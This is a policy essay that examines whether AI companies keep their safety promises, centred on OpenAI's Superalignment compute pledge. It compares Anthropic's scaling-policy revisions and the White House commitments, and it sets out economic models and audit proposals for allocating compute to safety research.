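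There may also be a bias in the other direction. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had more say over what was appropriate. If so, some safety research never reached the blog. Relying on titles is another source of error, since none of OpenAI's three posts about the Superalignment papers mentions safety or alignment in its title.

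Even a perfect count of publications would be a poor guide to compute. A study of two small models and a project that analyses GPT-4 each count as one, though the GPT-4 project may use thousands of times as much GPU time. Headcount is an even worse measure, since OpenAI could have given the same 25 people twenty times as many chips.

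## How other AI safety promises have fared

OpenAI's pledge might be typical of AI companies' safety promises, or it might be the worst case in an otherwise decent record. The companies have made enough other promises since 2023 to allow some comparison, although few involved giving up anything as valuable as a fifth of a company's chips.

### A scorecard for sixteen companies

In July 2023, the month of the compute pledge, OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and developing ways to label AI-generated sound and images. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

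In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using public information up to the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole group discussed the rest.

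The companies averaged 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%, just ahead of Anthropic on 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies selling models want to do anyway. Fourteen got full marks for labelling, but many of those made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. On protecting model weights, which can be expensive, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though some of those 11 may have had good security and preferred not to describe it. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible with 11 scores of zero and none above two thirds.)

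### How OpenAI came first

OpenAI could rank first in this table and still have broken its compute pledge, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed about themselves. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. That rule excluded Kahn's article and everything else former employees had told reporters.

The compute pledge also wasn't one of the eight commitments. The nearest indicator was whether a company advanced AI safety research, and OpenAI passed. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By the same rule, OpenAI would have kept its point for safety research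 after closing a safety research team.

One of the five indicators OpenAI failed was "Empower trust and safety teams". To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. Trust and safety staff mostly deal with abuse of current products, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI treated its Superalignment team. Still, it is striking that OpenAI, the top-scoring company, hadn't published enough to show that it supported its safety staff.

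A company could score zero either by breaking a promise or by keeping it without telling anyone, and it could score one for something it would have done anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommended that companies report on their progress six months after making a promise, partly to show whether the promise had changed anything. The 53% is therefore an estimate of how much companies had documented, and the true share of kept promises could be higher or lower.

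### A promise Anthropic kept

The White House commitments mostly covered things a responsible company might do anyway. A better comparison with the compute pledge is a promise that takes effect only when some condition is met and may then require large sacrifices. Anthropic made one in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards if the company's models reached certain levels of dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

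In May 2025, Anthropic faced the first expensive requirement of its safety commitment. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the quick tests for dangerous knowledge, but the company couldn't determine whether they had crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards. It activated those safeguards anyway. They included automated filters, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights.

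Anthropic could have used the uncertainty as a reason to wait, so this is good evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a company does. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and it could introduce the safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs", though it didn't publish the amount. The classifiers presumably use some computing power to check each conversation, and they may annoy customers who ask harmless questions about biology. But Anthropic could keep selling its models. Pausing would have been far more expensive, and Anthropic has since changed its promise to pause.

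### A promise Anthropic changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

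Anthropic mainly argues that the total danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses development to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was changing the promise before it had to keep it.

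Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out much harder to judge than it expected, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the safeguards it would need at higher safety levels might also be impossible for one company. It cited the research organisation RAND, which said in a report that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

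Critics describe the revision more bluntly. An unsigned online summary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, lists among the changes that it "drops the 2023 pause commitment". Anthropic would presumably object that it still promises to delay in some circumstances, which it sets out in an appendix about competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
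- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk contained, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It currently means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

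The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would lose the most from a pause in that case, because customers could switch to the competitor's model while Anthropic's was on hold. The critics are right that Anthropic gave up the part of the promise that competition was most likely to test.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since a pause by one careful lab might do little good if two careless ones continued. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic hoped that rivals and governments would follow its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and several governments later required companies to publish such policies. Anthropic still wasn't confident enough to keep a promise to stop on its own.

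Anthropic handled its change better than OpenAI handled its pledge. Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing a commitment, explained why, and kept a public log of changes between versions. OpenAI has never said that it changed the compute pledge, although its descriptions of the pledge did change.

The new policy also has some features the pledge lacked. It makes one staff member responsible for carrying it out, including "the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model if the public version leaves out information an expert would need. The reviewers can publish criticism but can't stop a release.

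Anthropic also still controls the wording. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since February, as many as in the previous two and a half years. Outsiders will find it hard to rely on a promise that changes every few weeks, even if the revisions are all minor or make the policy stricter.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had an explicit exception for competition since April 2025. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High level of dangerous ability, and during development as well if the level is Critical. But if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line when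 it appeared.

The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* adds conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had done this. It could then relax its safeguards only if it judged that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admitted the change, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It would also have to share information to support its claim that they were more protective. The public admission is valuable because outsiders would at least know the standard had changed.

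However, the other conditions become easier to meet the worse the rival behaves. Suppose another company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons and has no safeguards. A similar model from OpenAI would then add less danger, so OpenAI could more easily conclude that weaker safeguards wouldn't raise the overall risk. OpenAI would also need few safeguards to stay more protective than that company, and it would judge for itself whether it met these conditions.

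Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the exception. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything publicly at that step.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception so far. It paused in August 2026 while Anthropic carried on. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, the first time it had placed a model at that level. The pause is a second example of a company accepting delays to honour a safety policy, though the delay was weeks rather than years and OpenAI kept only part of its promise.

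In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework two weeks before the rating. The announcement of the rating linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI therefore seems to have judged its first Critical model by rules it had already decided to replace.

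Some of these policies now have legal backing. California, New York and the EU have begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those legal requirements, so part of the Preparedness Framework remains a voluntary promise.

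### The White House accord of 2026

Anthropic still makes some promises without waiting for its competitors, such as giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which Altman soon matched. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company was "unilaterally committing" to this, and reports that he said evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. Such access could embarrass a company, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a model. Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development, by contrast, relied on governments and on cooperation between companies.

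On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page accord has four points. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the first two commit each company to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to empower an internal team to make sure the monitoring works. The other two call for outside assessment and for an independent board committee to review the company's progress.

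None of the reported terms includes a number or a deadline. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce them, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", but Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks was more positive, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility".

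Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each type of company and open to public checking. The accord does a little better than the 2023 commitments on checking because it includes outside assessors. It is no more precise, though. Its promise to empower an internal team closely resembles the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams, and only Google, of the six companies that signed the accord, had been able to show that it kept the earlier promise. The accord also isn't suited to each type of company, since the same four points apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and to companies that mainly train frontier models.

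It is too early to say whether the six will keep their word. OpenAI counted its embedded assessors towards the accord within two months, but the terms are so loose that almost any serious outside review might qualify.

### The promises side by side

The costs in this table are rough judgements, since the companies haven't published them.

| Promise | Cost to the company | Precision | Outside checking | Outcome so far |
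|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge, 2023 | High at first, then a shrinking share of its chips | A percentage and a period, but no schedule or list of what counts | None | Disputed; the Superalignment team very likely got far less than a fifth |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly low | Vague | None planned; academics later scored disclosures | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average |
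| Anthropic's stricter safeguards | Moderate; "reasonable" by its own account | Detailed | Limited; the evidence on cost is Anthropic's own | Kept in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Potentially very high | Detailed for early levels, mostly undefined for later ones | Anthropic judged its own models | Replaced in February 2026, before it forced a pause |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models | Weeks of delay to some research | Levels defined, but OpenAI decides which safeguards are enough | Only where OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Partly kept in 2026 |
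| OpenAI's employee-like access for evaluators, 2026 | Low | No agreed standard | The promise is itself a form of checking | Begun, with less access than an employee has |
| White House accord, 2026 | Low so far | No reported numbers or deadlines | Outside assessors, but no enforcement | Too early to tell |

The two most expensive promises, the compute pledge and Anthropic's commitment to pause, have fared worst. That fits the economic argument that companies struggle to keep promises that become costly. But seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since three involve only OpenAI and two involve only Anthropic.

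Whether a company must keep a promise before it can launch a product may matter more than how precise the promise is. The compute pledge collapsed even though it specified a percentage and a period, and most of the other promises had neither. Anthropic said it wanted its policy to make safeguards a requirement for launching and training models. Staff who were eager to release a model then had a reason to help finish the safeguards. OpenAI could launch GPT-4o without first giving the Superalignment team its GPUs.

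The choice of cases is also biased, because the press rarely reports that a company kept a promise. If OpenAI had approved the team's requests every quarter, Kahn would have had no story and few people would now remember the pledge. A list drawn from press coverage will therefore make AI companies look less reliable than they are.

Evidence from the companies has the opposite bias. The best example of a kept promise rests mostly on Anthropic's own account, and the White House scores depend entirely on what companies chose to publish. Some broken promises will never become public, especially if the people who know about them have signed confidentiality agreements. A company can also revise a promise before it falls due, as Anthropic did, so that it never counts as broken.

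To estimate fairly how often companies keep their safety promises, researchers would need to list every promise when it was made and check each one when it came due. Wang and colleagues came closest, because they started with a fixed set of commitments rather than with scandals. But even with full access to company records, a single average would combine promises to report a model's abilities, which all 16 companies kept, with promises to stop training a model. A lab could therefore score well while abandoning every promise that required a large sacrifice.

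## What economic theory says about promises to spend on safety

A lab that promises computing power to safety research gets much of the benefit right away, because good researchers apply for jobs and politicians and journalists think better of the company. The lab has to provide the chips later, when its other teams also want them. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that someone can benefit from making a promise but no longer benefit from keeping it when it falls due.

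### When a lab keeps its word

Suppose a lab has made such a promise and must now decide what to do with a batch of chips. It values the safety research they would support at 3, in whatever units it uses to compare projects. Breaking its word would cost it 2, because some staff would leave and outsiders would trust it less. It keeps the promise only if

value of the research + penalty for breaking the promise ≥ value of the chips elsewhere.

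If the chips would earn 4 elsewhere, the lab keeps its promise, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. Without the penalty, it would break the promise. If the chips would earn 8, the lab breaks its promise and ends up 3 better off, even after the penalty. The recruits and goodwill from the announcement don't affect the choice because the lab has already received them.

This can happen without anyone lying, because the managers may have expected the chips to be worth 4 and intended to keep the promise.

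Competition can double what a lab loses by keeping its chips on safety research. Suppose the chips could run a popular new feature instead. If the lab has no close competitor, most users put up with a delay, and the lab loses 4 in sales. If a competitor offers something just as good, some users switch and don't come back, which costs the lab another 4, for a total of 8. The lab may then drop the safety research even if it values it as much as ever.

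The lab would keep its promise when the chips are worth 8 only if breaking it brought a penalty of at least 5. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary commitments carry no penalties for noncompliance, so the penalty has to come from staff, customers and the public, who must first find out that the lab broke its promise. If they have a one in five chance of finding out, a penalty of 5 affects the lab's decision only as much as a certain penalty of 1. They are even less likely to find out if the promise has no clear schedule, since the lab can say it will catch up later.

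The 3 is only what the research is worth to the lab. If the research would help protect everyone from a dangerous AI system, it might be worth 30 to the public, but the lab would still compare its own 3, plus the penalty, with 8. This is the usual economic argument for regulation. But an unbreakable promise also has a drawback, because the research might be a dead end and the chips might do more good elsewhere.

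### What would have made the pledge more credible

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The report recommends costly signals, statements or actions that lead the sender to lose money, reputation or political standing if it fails to follow through. CSET describes four kinds, which differ mainly in when the sender bears the loss. The last two columns of the table apply them to OpenAI's pledge.

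| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | What it could have meant for the pledge | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | If it backs down | A public promise | Made one |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Chips that OpenAI couldn't take back | Nothing known |
| Instalment costs | Over time, after the promise | Chips every quarter, with published accounts | Gave the team very little, insiders say, and published no accounts |
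| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some back | Early research that might later improve products | Some, such as the code critic |

The pledge was mostly a tied-hands signal. This is the easiest kind to send, because the company loses nothing unless it breaks its word and people notice. When news of the broken pledge came out, OpenAI got bad press and a letter from five senators, and it lost researchers, though some might have left anyway.

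OpenAI's pledge would have been harder to break if the company had sunk the cost up front. If it had given the team its own cluster of GPUs in July 2023, or prepaid for cloud time that only the team could use, managers would have had to take that compute away to break the promise. Instead, the team had to request compute, and managers only had to turn the requests down, which is easier to do and harder for outsiders to notice.

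CSET's examples of instalment costs include tools that account for how data centres use AI chips. Quarterly accounts of OpenAI's chip use would have divided its four-year promise into about sixteen smaller ones, each with its own deadline. A shortfall in the first quarter would have been a small embarrassment, but the team would still have existed and could have complained.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes a signal's "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal successfully without doing what it implies. A compute pledge is easy to fake in this sense, even if nobody intends to fake it. OpenAI could use its pledge to recruit people in the summer of 2023, long before those recruits could tell whether the chips would arrive. The paper also discusses how a signal's meaning can change in response to bad incentives. Since 2024, researchers have had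 good reason to trust such pledges less, which makes recruiting harder for a lab that intends to keep one.

### A model of how a lab should divide its chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines who should give up chips if safety research is to get more. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites OpenAI's pledge as an early commitment to set aside compute for safety research.

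In the model, Gan assumes that a lab starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The model covers a period of very fast progress, from when AI can do all of a lab's software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers are one group's judgement, taken from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026.

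More compute helps both kinds of research, with diminishing returns. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share cuts its speed by about 29%. This delays the end of the period by only about four months, because the lab's total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Compared with a lab that gives safety 5% of its compute, a lab with a different share learns at a rate of

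½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

The first half is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab discovers by studying models already in use. Quadrupling the compute to a 20% share would make learning only 50% faster.

A regulator then minimizes the chance of disaster without taking more than a set amount of service from customers or delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months. In Gan's main case, that amount is 11.5% of the service customers would have received during the period. If all the extra chips for safety come from customers, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 58%. Giving safety more of its chips early lowers the chance to 51%. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the early approach would lower it to 14%.

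### Customers or capability research?

Taking chips from customers immediately worsens their service but doesn't delay capability progress. Taking chips from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability arrives but also keeps the lab at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's main case, the extra time to build safety knowledge has the larger effect, and a chip taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers.

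But this delay hurts customers too. They wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up at the end of the period. Gan finds that if customers could then use more than about 63.5% of the lab's compute, they lose less by giving up chips now than by waiting. If they could use only a smaller share, capability research should give up chips as well.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how a lab already splits its compute between research and customers. If research takes more than 64%, the lab gives up less by drawing on capability research, however much compute customers could use. By the estimates Gan cites, OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, so its best source could have changed within a year. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implies that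 at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work, though the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

If this rule had applied to OpenAI in 2024, the Superalignment team's missing chips should have come from capability research. The rule may well not have applied, because the model describes far more advanced AI than OpenAI had then. The 63.5% threshold also depends heavily on how customers value extra service. Under the other assumptions in Gan's main comparison, it ranges from 36.5% to 240%, and a threshold above 100% means that capability research should always contribute.

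### What it costs to promise in advance

A lab could object that it can't sensibly promise a fixed share before it knows how well safety research will work. Gan tested this by having the regulator choose one fixed split without knowing which of 13 versions of the model was true. In one version, safety research was only a quarter as productive as in the main case. In another, safety knowledge lost some of its value as models grew stronger.

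In the ten versions where safety research didn't also advance capabilities, the chance of disaster under the fixed split was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best fixed split the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge.

The loss was larger when safety work also made models more powerful. For these cases, Gan assumed that a chip used for safety would speed up capability research a fifth as much as a chip used directly for that research. The loss was then up to 5.9 points in Gan's main case, mostly because the regulator missed an opportunity to require more safety work. Safety work that also advances capabilities delays progress less and so harms customers less, and a regulator who had known this could have justified requiring more of it.

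Gan's result undercuts the argument for leaving a promise vague, but it concerns a promised share of all the lab's compute. OpenAI pledged a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share as the lab grows.

It can make sense for safety's share of compute to fall over time. Gan finds that safety should usually get more compute early on, relative to serving customers, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. In one of the best schedules, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to their final level.

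That would count against OpenAI if it planned to provide most of the pledged compute in the final year, as one reading of the pledge allows. But Gan makes an exception for safety research that becomes much more productive as models improve. The exception would apply only if productivity more than tripled over the period, and Leike expected automation to bring a much bigger improvement. Saving chips for later could therefore have been a good plan, provided OpenAI announced it and reserved the chips.

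Gan's model can't show whether a lab would keep such a promise, because the lab in it has no aims of its own, and the regulator sees how the lab uses every chip and can enforce the regulator's decisions. Rivals are reflected only in the 12-month limit on delays. Models of AI races include rivals, but they can leave out the promise. Gan describes one by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. A model like this can help explain why a lab might promise too little, but not why it would break a promise, because a firm that chooses only once never has to decide whether to stick to its choice.

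### Minimum shares and rising shares

In the example, the problem arose because competition raised the value of the chips from 4 to 8. A legal minimum for every lab would address that cause, since a lab loses fewer customers by keeping its promise if its rivals have to give up chips too.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher, suggests that the US government require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, so that little would be lost if labs in effect used it all for capability work, and would rise once the rules seemed to be working. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

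A US law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. If that is right, a national minimum could hold for a while, but the pressure to weaken it would grow as the lead shrank.

The group would eventually prefer to limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each lab's work is. It acknowledges that this might do little for long-term safety research, since labs would concentrate on the risks that assessors were about to measure. The Superalignment team did long-term research, so a minimum share would have protected its work better than a limit on risk.

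ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a share that rises with capability. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores how capable models are. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Under the proposal, labs would have to give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models reached 205, and more after that. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often makes up at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. ptd also assumes that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every five points, which would make a model at 205 over a hundred times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. ptd admits that this is a heavy simplification.

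The trigger is more convincing than the numbers. A lab that has agreed in advance to raise its safety share at a certain score can't easily claim later that the time isn't right. But the share would be highest just when the chips were most valuable to the lab, which is when a lab in the example would break its promise. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause before it had to pause. A small share that starts now is a better test of whether labs will comply, and the AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum of 5% to 20% soon.

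### Totals, deadlines and audits

Some improvements to such pledges would need no law. In 2023, OpenAI could have published the number of chip-hours it would provide each quarter, along with a list of the work that counted. The Superalignment team could then have measured any shortfall every three months. A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute was roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, which would provide about 44 million chip-hours a quarter if they ran all the time.

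In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a much fuller system for reporting compute use. A lab would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. It would convert the chip hours into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. In their invented example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research.

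Auditors would have to check that the lab had sorted the visible jobs correctly and that it had no chips they couldn't see. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks. For example, if the government forbade labs to use their newest models for research, auditors would need a full account of a lab's chips to know it wasn't running those models on other machines.

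Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a lab trying to cheat. They believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all the lab's compute, the error could exceed the 4% that their example allots to other research. Such an audit would catch a lab that had promised 25% for safety and delivered 2%, but it couldn't determine whether the figure was 4% or 8%.

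Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation among three measurements the company wants to share with the public, and says that outside evaluators will monitor them. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers a single week and, as Gan notes, relies on best-effort labels, but it is more than OpenAI appears to have published.

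Outside evaluators may be unable to publish their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. A single percentage for safety compute would probably reveal less to competitors than METR's evidence, so a lab would have a weaker reason to hide it.

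### Legal liability

Dean and Larsen want labs to face legal consequences for false reports. They suggest that labs first publish their compute figures in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, then report them in financial disclosures or under a regulation with serious penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if mistakes could get them into trouble. Even then, executives could lie or staff could mislead them.

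Financial filings have already proved useful. Anthropic had to describe its costs to investors, which let Gan work out a limit on the share of its compute that went to paying customers.

A law against false reports would not penalize a lab that truthfully reported giving safety 1% of its compute. The lab could be penalized for the low share itself only if a government set a minimum or the lab signed a contract that someone else could enforce. In the example, honest reporting makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered, so the penalty has more effect on the lab's decision. But if the penalty is only 2, the lab still breaks its promise when the chips are worth 8.

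### Telling safety compute from capability compute

Counting chip-hours is easier than deciding whether they were spent on safety. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and a lab will always know more about its projects than a regulator does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, served both purposes. Weak-to-strong generalization is also hard to classify, because the Superalignment team measured the method's success by how much of a strong model's ability it drew out.

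Dean and Larsen would count anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly think that in doubtful cases it is much worse to classify capability research as something else than to make the opposite mistake. They would also worry less about jobs that use little compute.

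These rules would have made it much harder for OpenAI to meet its pledge. Human feedback training would presumably count as capability research. Monitoring current models would have its own category, so OpenAI couldn't count it as research on controlling future ones. The drawback is that a lab would get no credit for safety research with useful side effects. If Pachocki is right that progress in alignment is tied to progress in AI generally, the rules would exclude some of the best safety work, and a lab might fill its quota with projects chosen mainly because they improved nothing else.

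The AI Futures Project's proposed safety minimum would avoid most of this sorting by requiring labs to publish the results and nearly all the code. A lab that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But labs might keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to their best models. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and have auditors check them.

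Labs could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. In CSET's terms this is a sunk cost, because the lab's managers can't take the chips back to use for a product. But outside researchers might have no access to the newest models, even with plenty of chips. The Superalignment team could experiment on GPT-4 because it worked inside OpenAI.

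## Whether competition, company politics or a vague promise explains what happened

OpenAI's board crisis was a rare event, but AI companies often run short of chips. The case may be specific to OpenAI if the Superalignment team went without compute mainly because its senior leader lost a power struggle, but the same thing could happen at any lab if the reason was that ChatGPT needed the GPUs.

Critics, insiders and OpenAI itself have offered five explanations. More than one can be true. The table shows how the company's records should differ depending on which explanation is the main one.

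| Explanation | When refusals begin | Other research teams | Around product launches | Other alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products needed the chips | Early, since OpenAI was already short | Also refused | More refusals | Also short |
| Sutskever lost his standing | After 17 November 2023 | No change | No pattern | No change |
| Leaders doubted the research | Whenever the doubts arose | Approved if their projects looked better | No pattern | Practical work does well |
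| The promise was too vague to enforce | Whenever something else strains the budget | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| OpenAI meant something else | From the start | No prediction | No prediction | Gets much of the 20%, or OpenAI holds it in reserve |

### Chips and product launches

Leike blamed "shiny products", while Saunders told senators that "the incentives to prioritize rapid development apply to the entire industry".

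OpenAI was short of chips before the pledge, and its customers were suffering as a result. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout about a huge chips*, relays what Altman reportedly told a group of developers in May 2023. In March, OpenAI had announced a version of GPT-4 that could handle 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, four times the usual limit, but few customers had received it, and Altman blamed the lack of GPUs. OpenAI's services had also become slower and less reliable, which made companies reluctant to build on them, while Google and smaller rivals were releasing competing products.

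OpenAI therefore struggled to supply the longer inputs it announced in 2023, as well as the compute it pledged that year. Paying customers had to wait for the longer inputs, and the delay had nothing to do with safety.

Altman's plans for the rest of the year would mostly have added to the demand for chips. He wanted to let more customers use longer inputs, make GPT-4 easier to adapt to particular uses, and add a memory of past conversations. He also wanted to make GPT-4 cheaper to run, which would have freed some chips. He reportedly said in 2023 that OpenAI would rather have more capacity for serving users than for training if forced to choose, though it was short of both.

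The shortage was most visible in November, when OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers eight days after introducing custom versions of ChatGPT at its first developer conference, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company is pausing new sign-ups to manage*. OpenAI was turning away paying customers, so it had few chips to spare, and a researcher who asked for extra GPU time that week probably wouldn't have got it, whatever the project. In February 2024 Altman was reportedly in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more chips, so he evidently didn't expect the shortage to end soon.

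All this makes competition for chips a plausible cause, but the evidence doesn't link it to the refusals. OpenAI introduced a synthetic voice called Sky in September 2023, the custom versions of ChatGPT in November and GPT-4o the following May. Nobody has published when managers turned down the team's requests, so we can't tell whether the refusals clustered around those launches. The evidence that other researchers also lost chips to products comes from Brockman's remarks about the image generator, which OpenAI launched ten months after the team closed.

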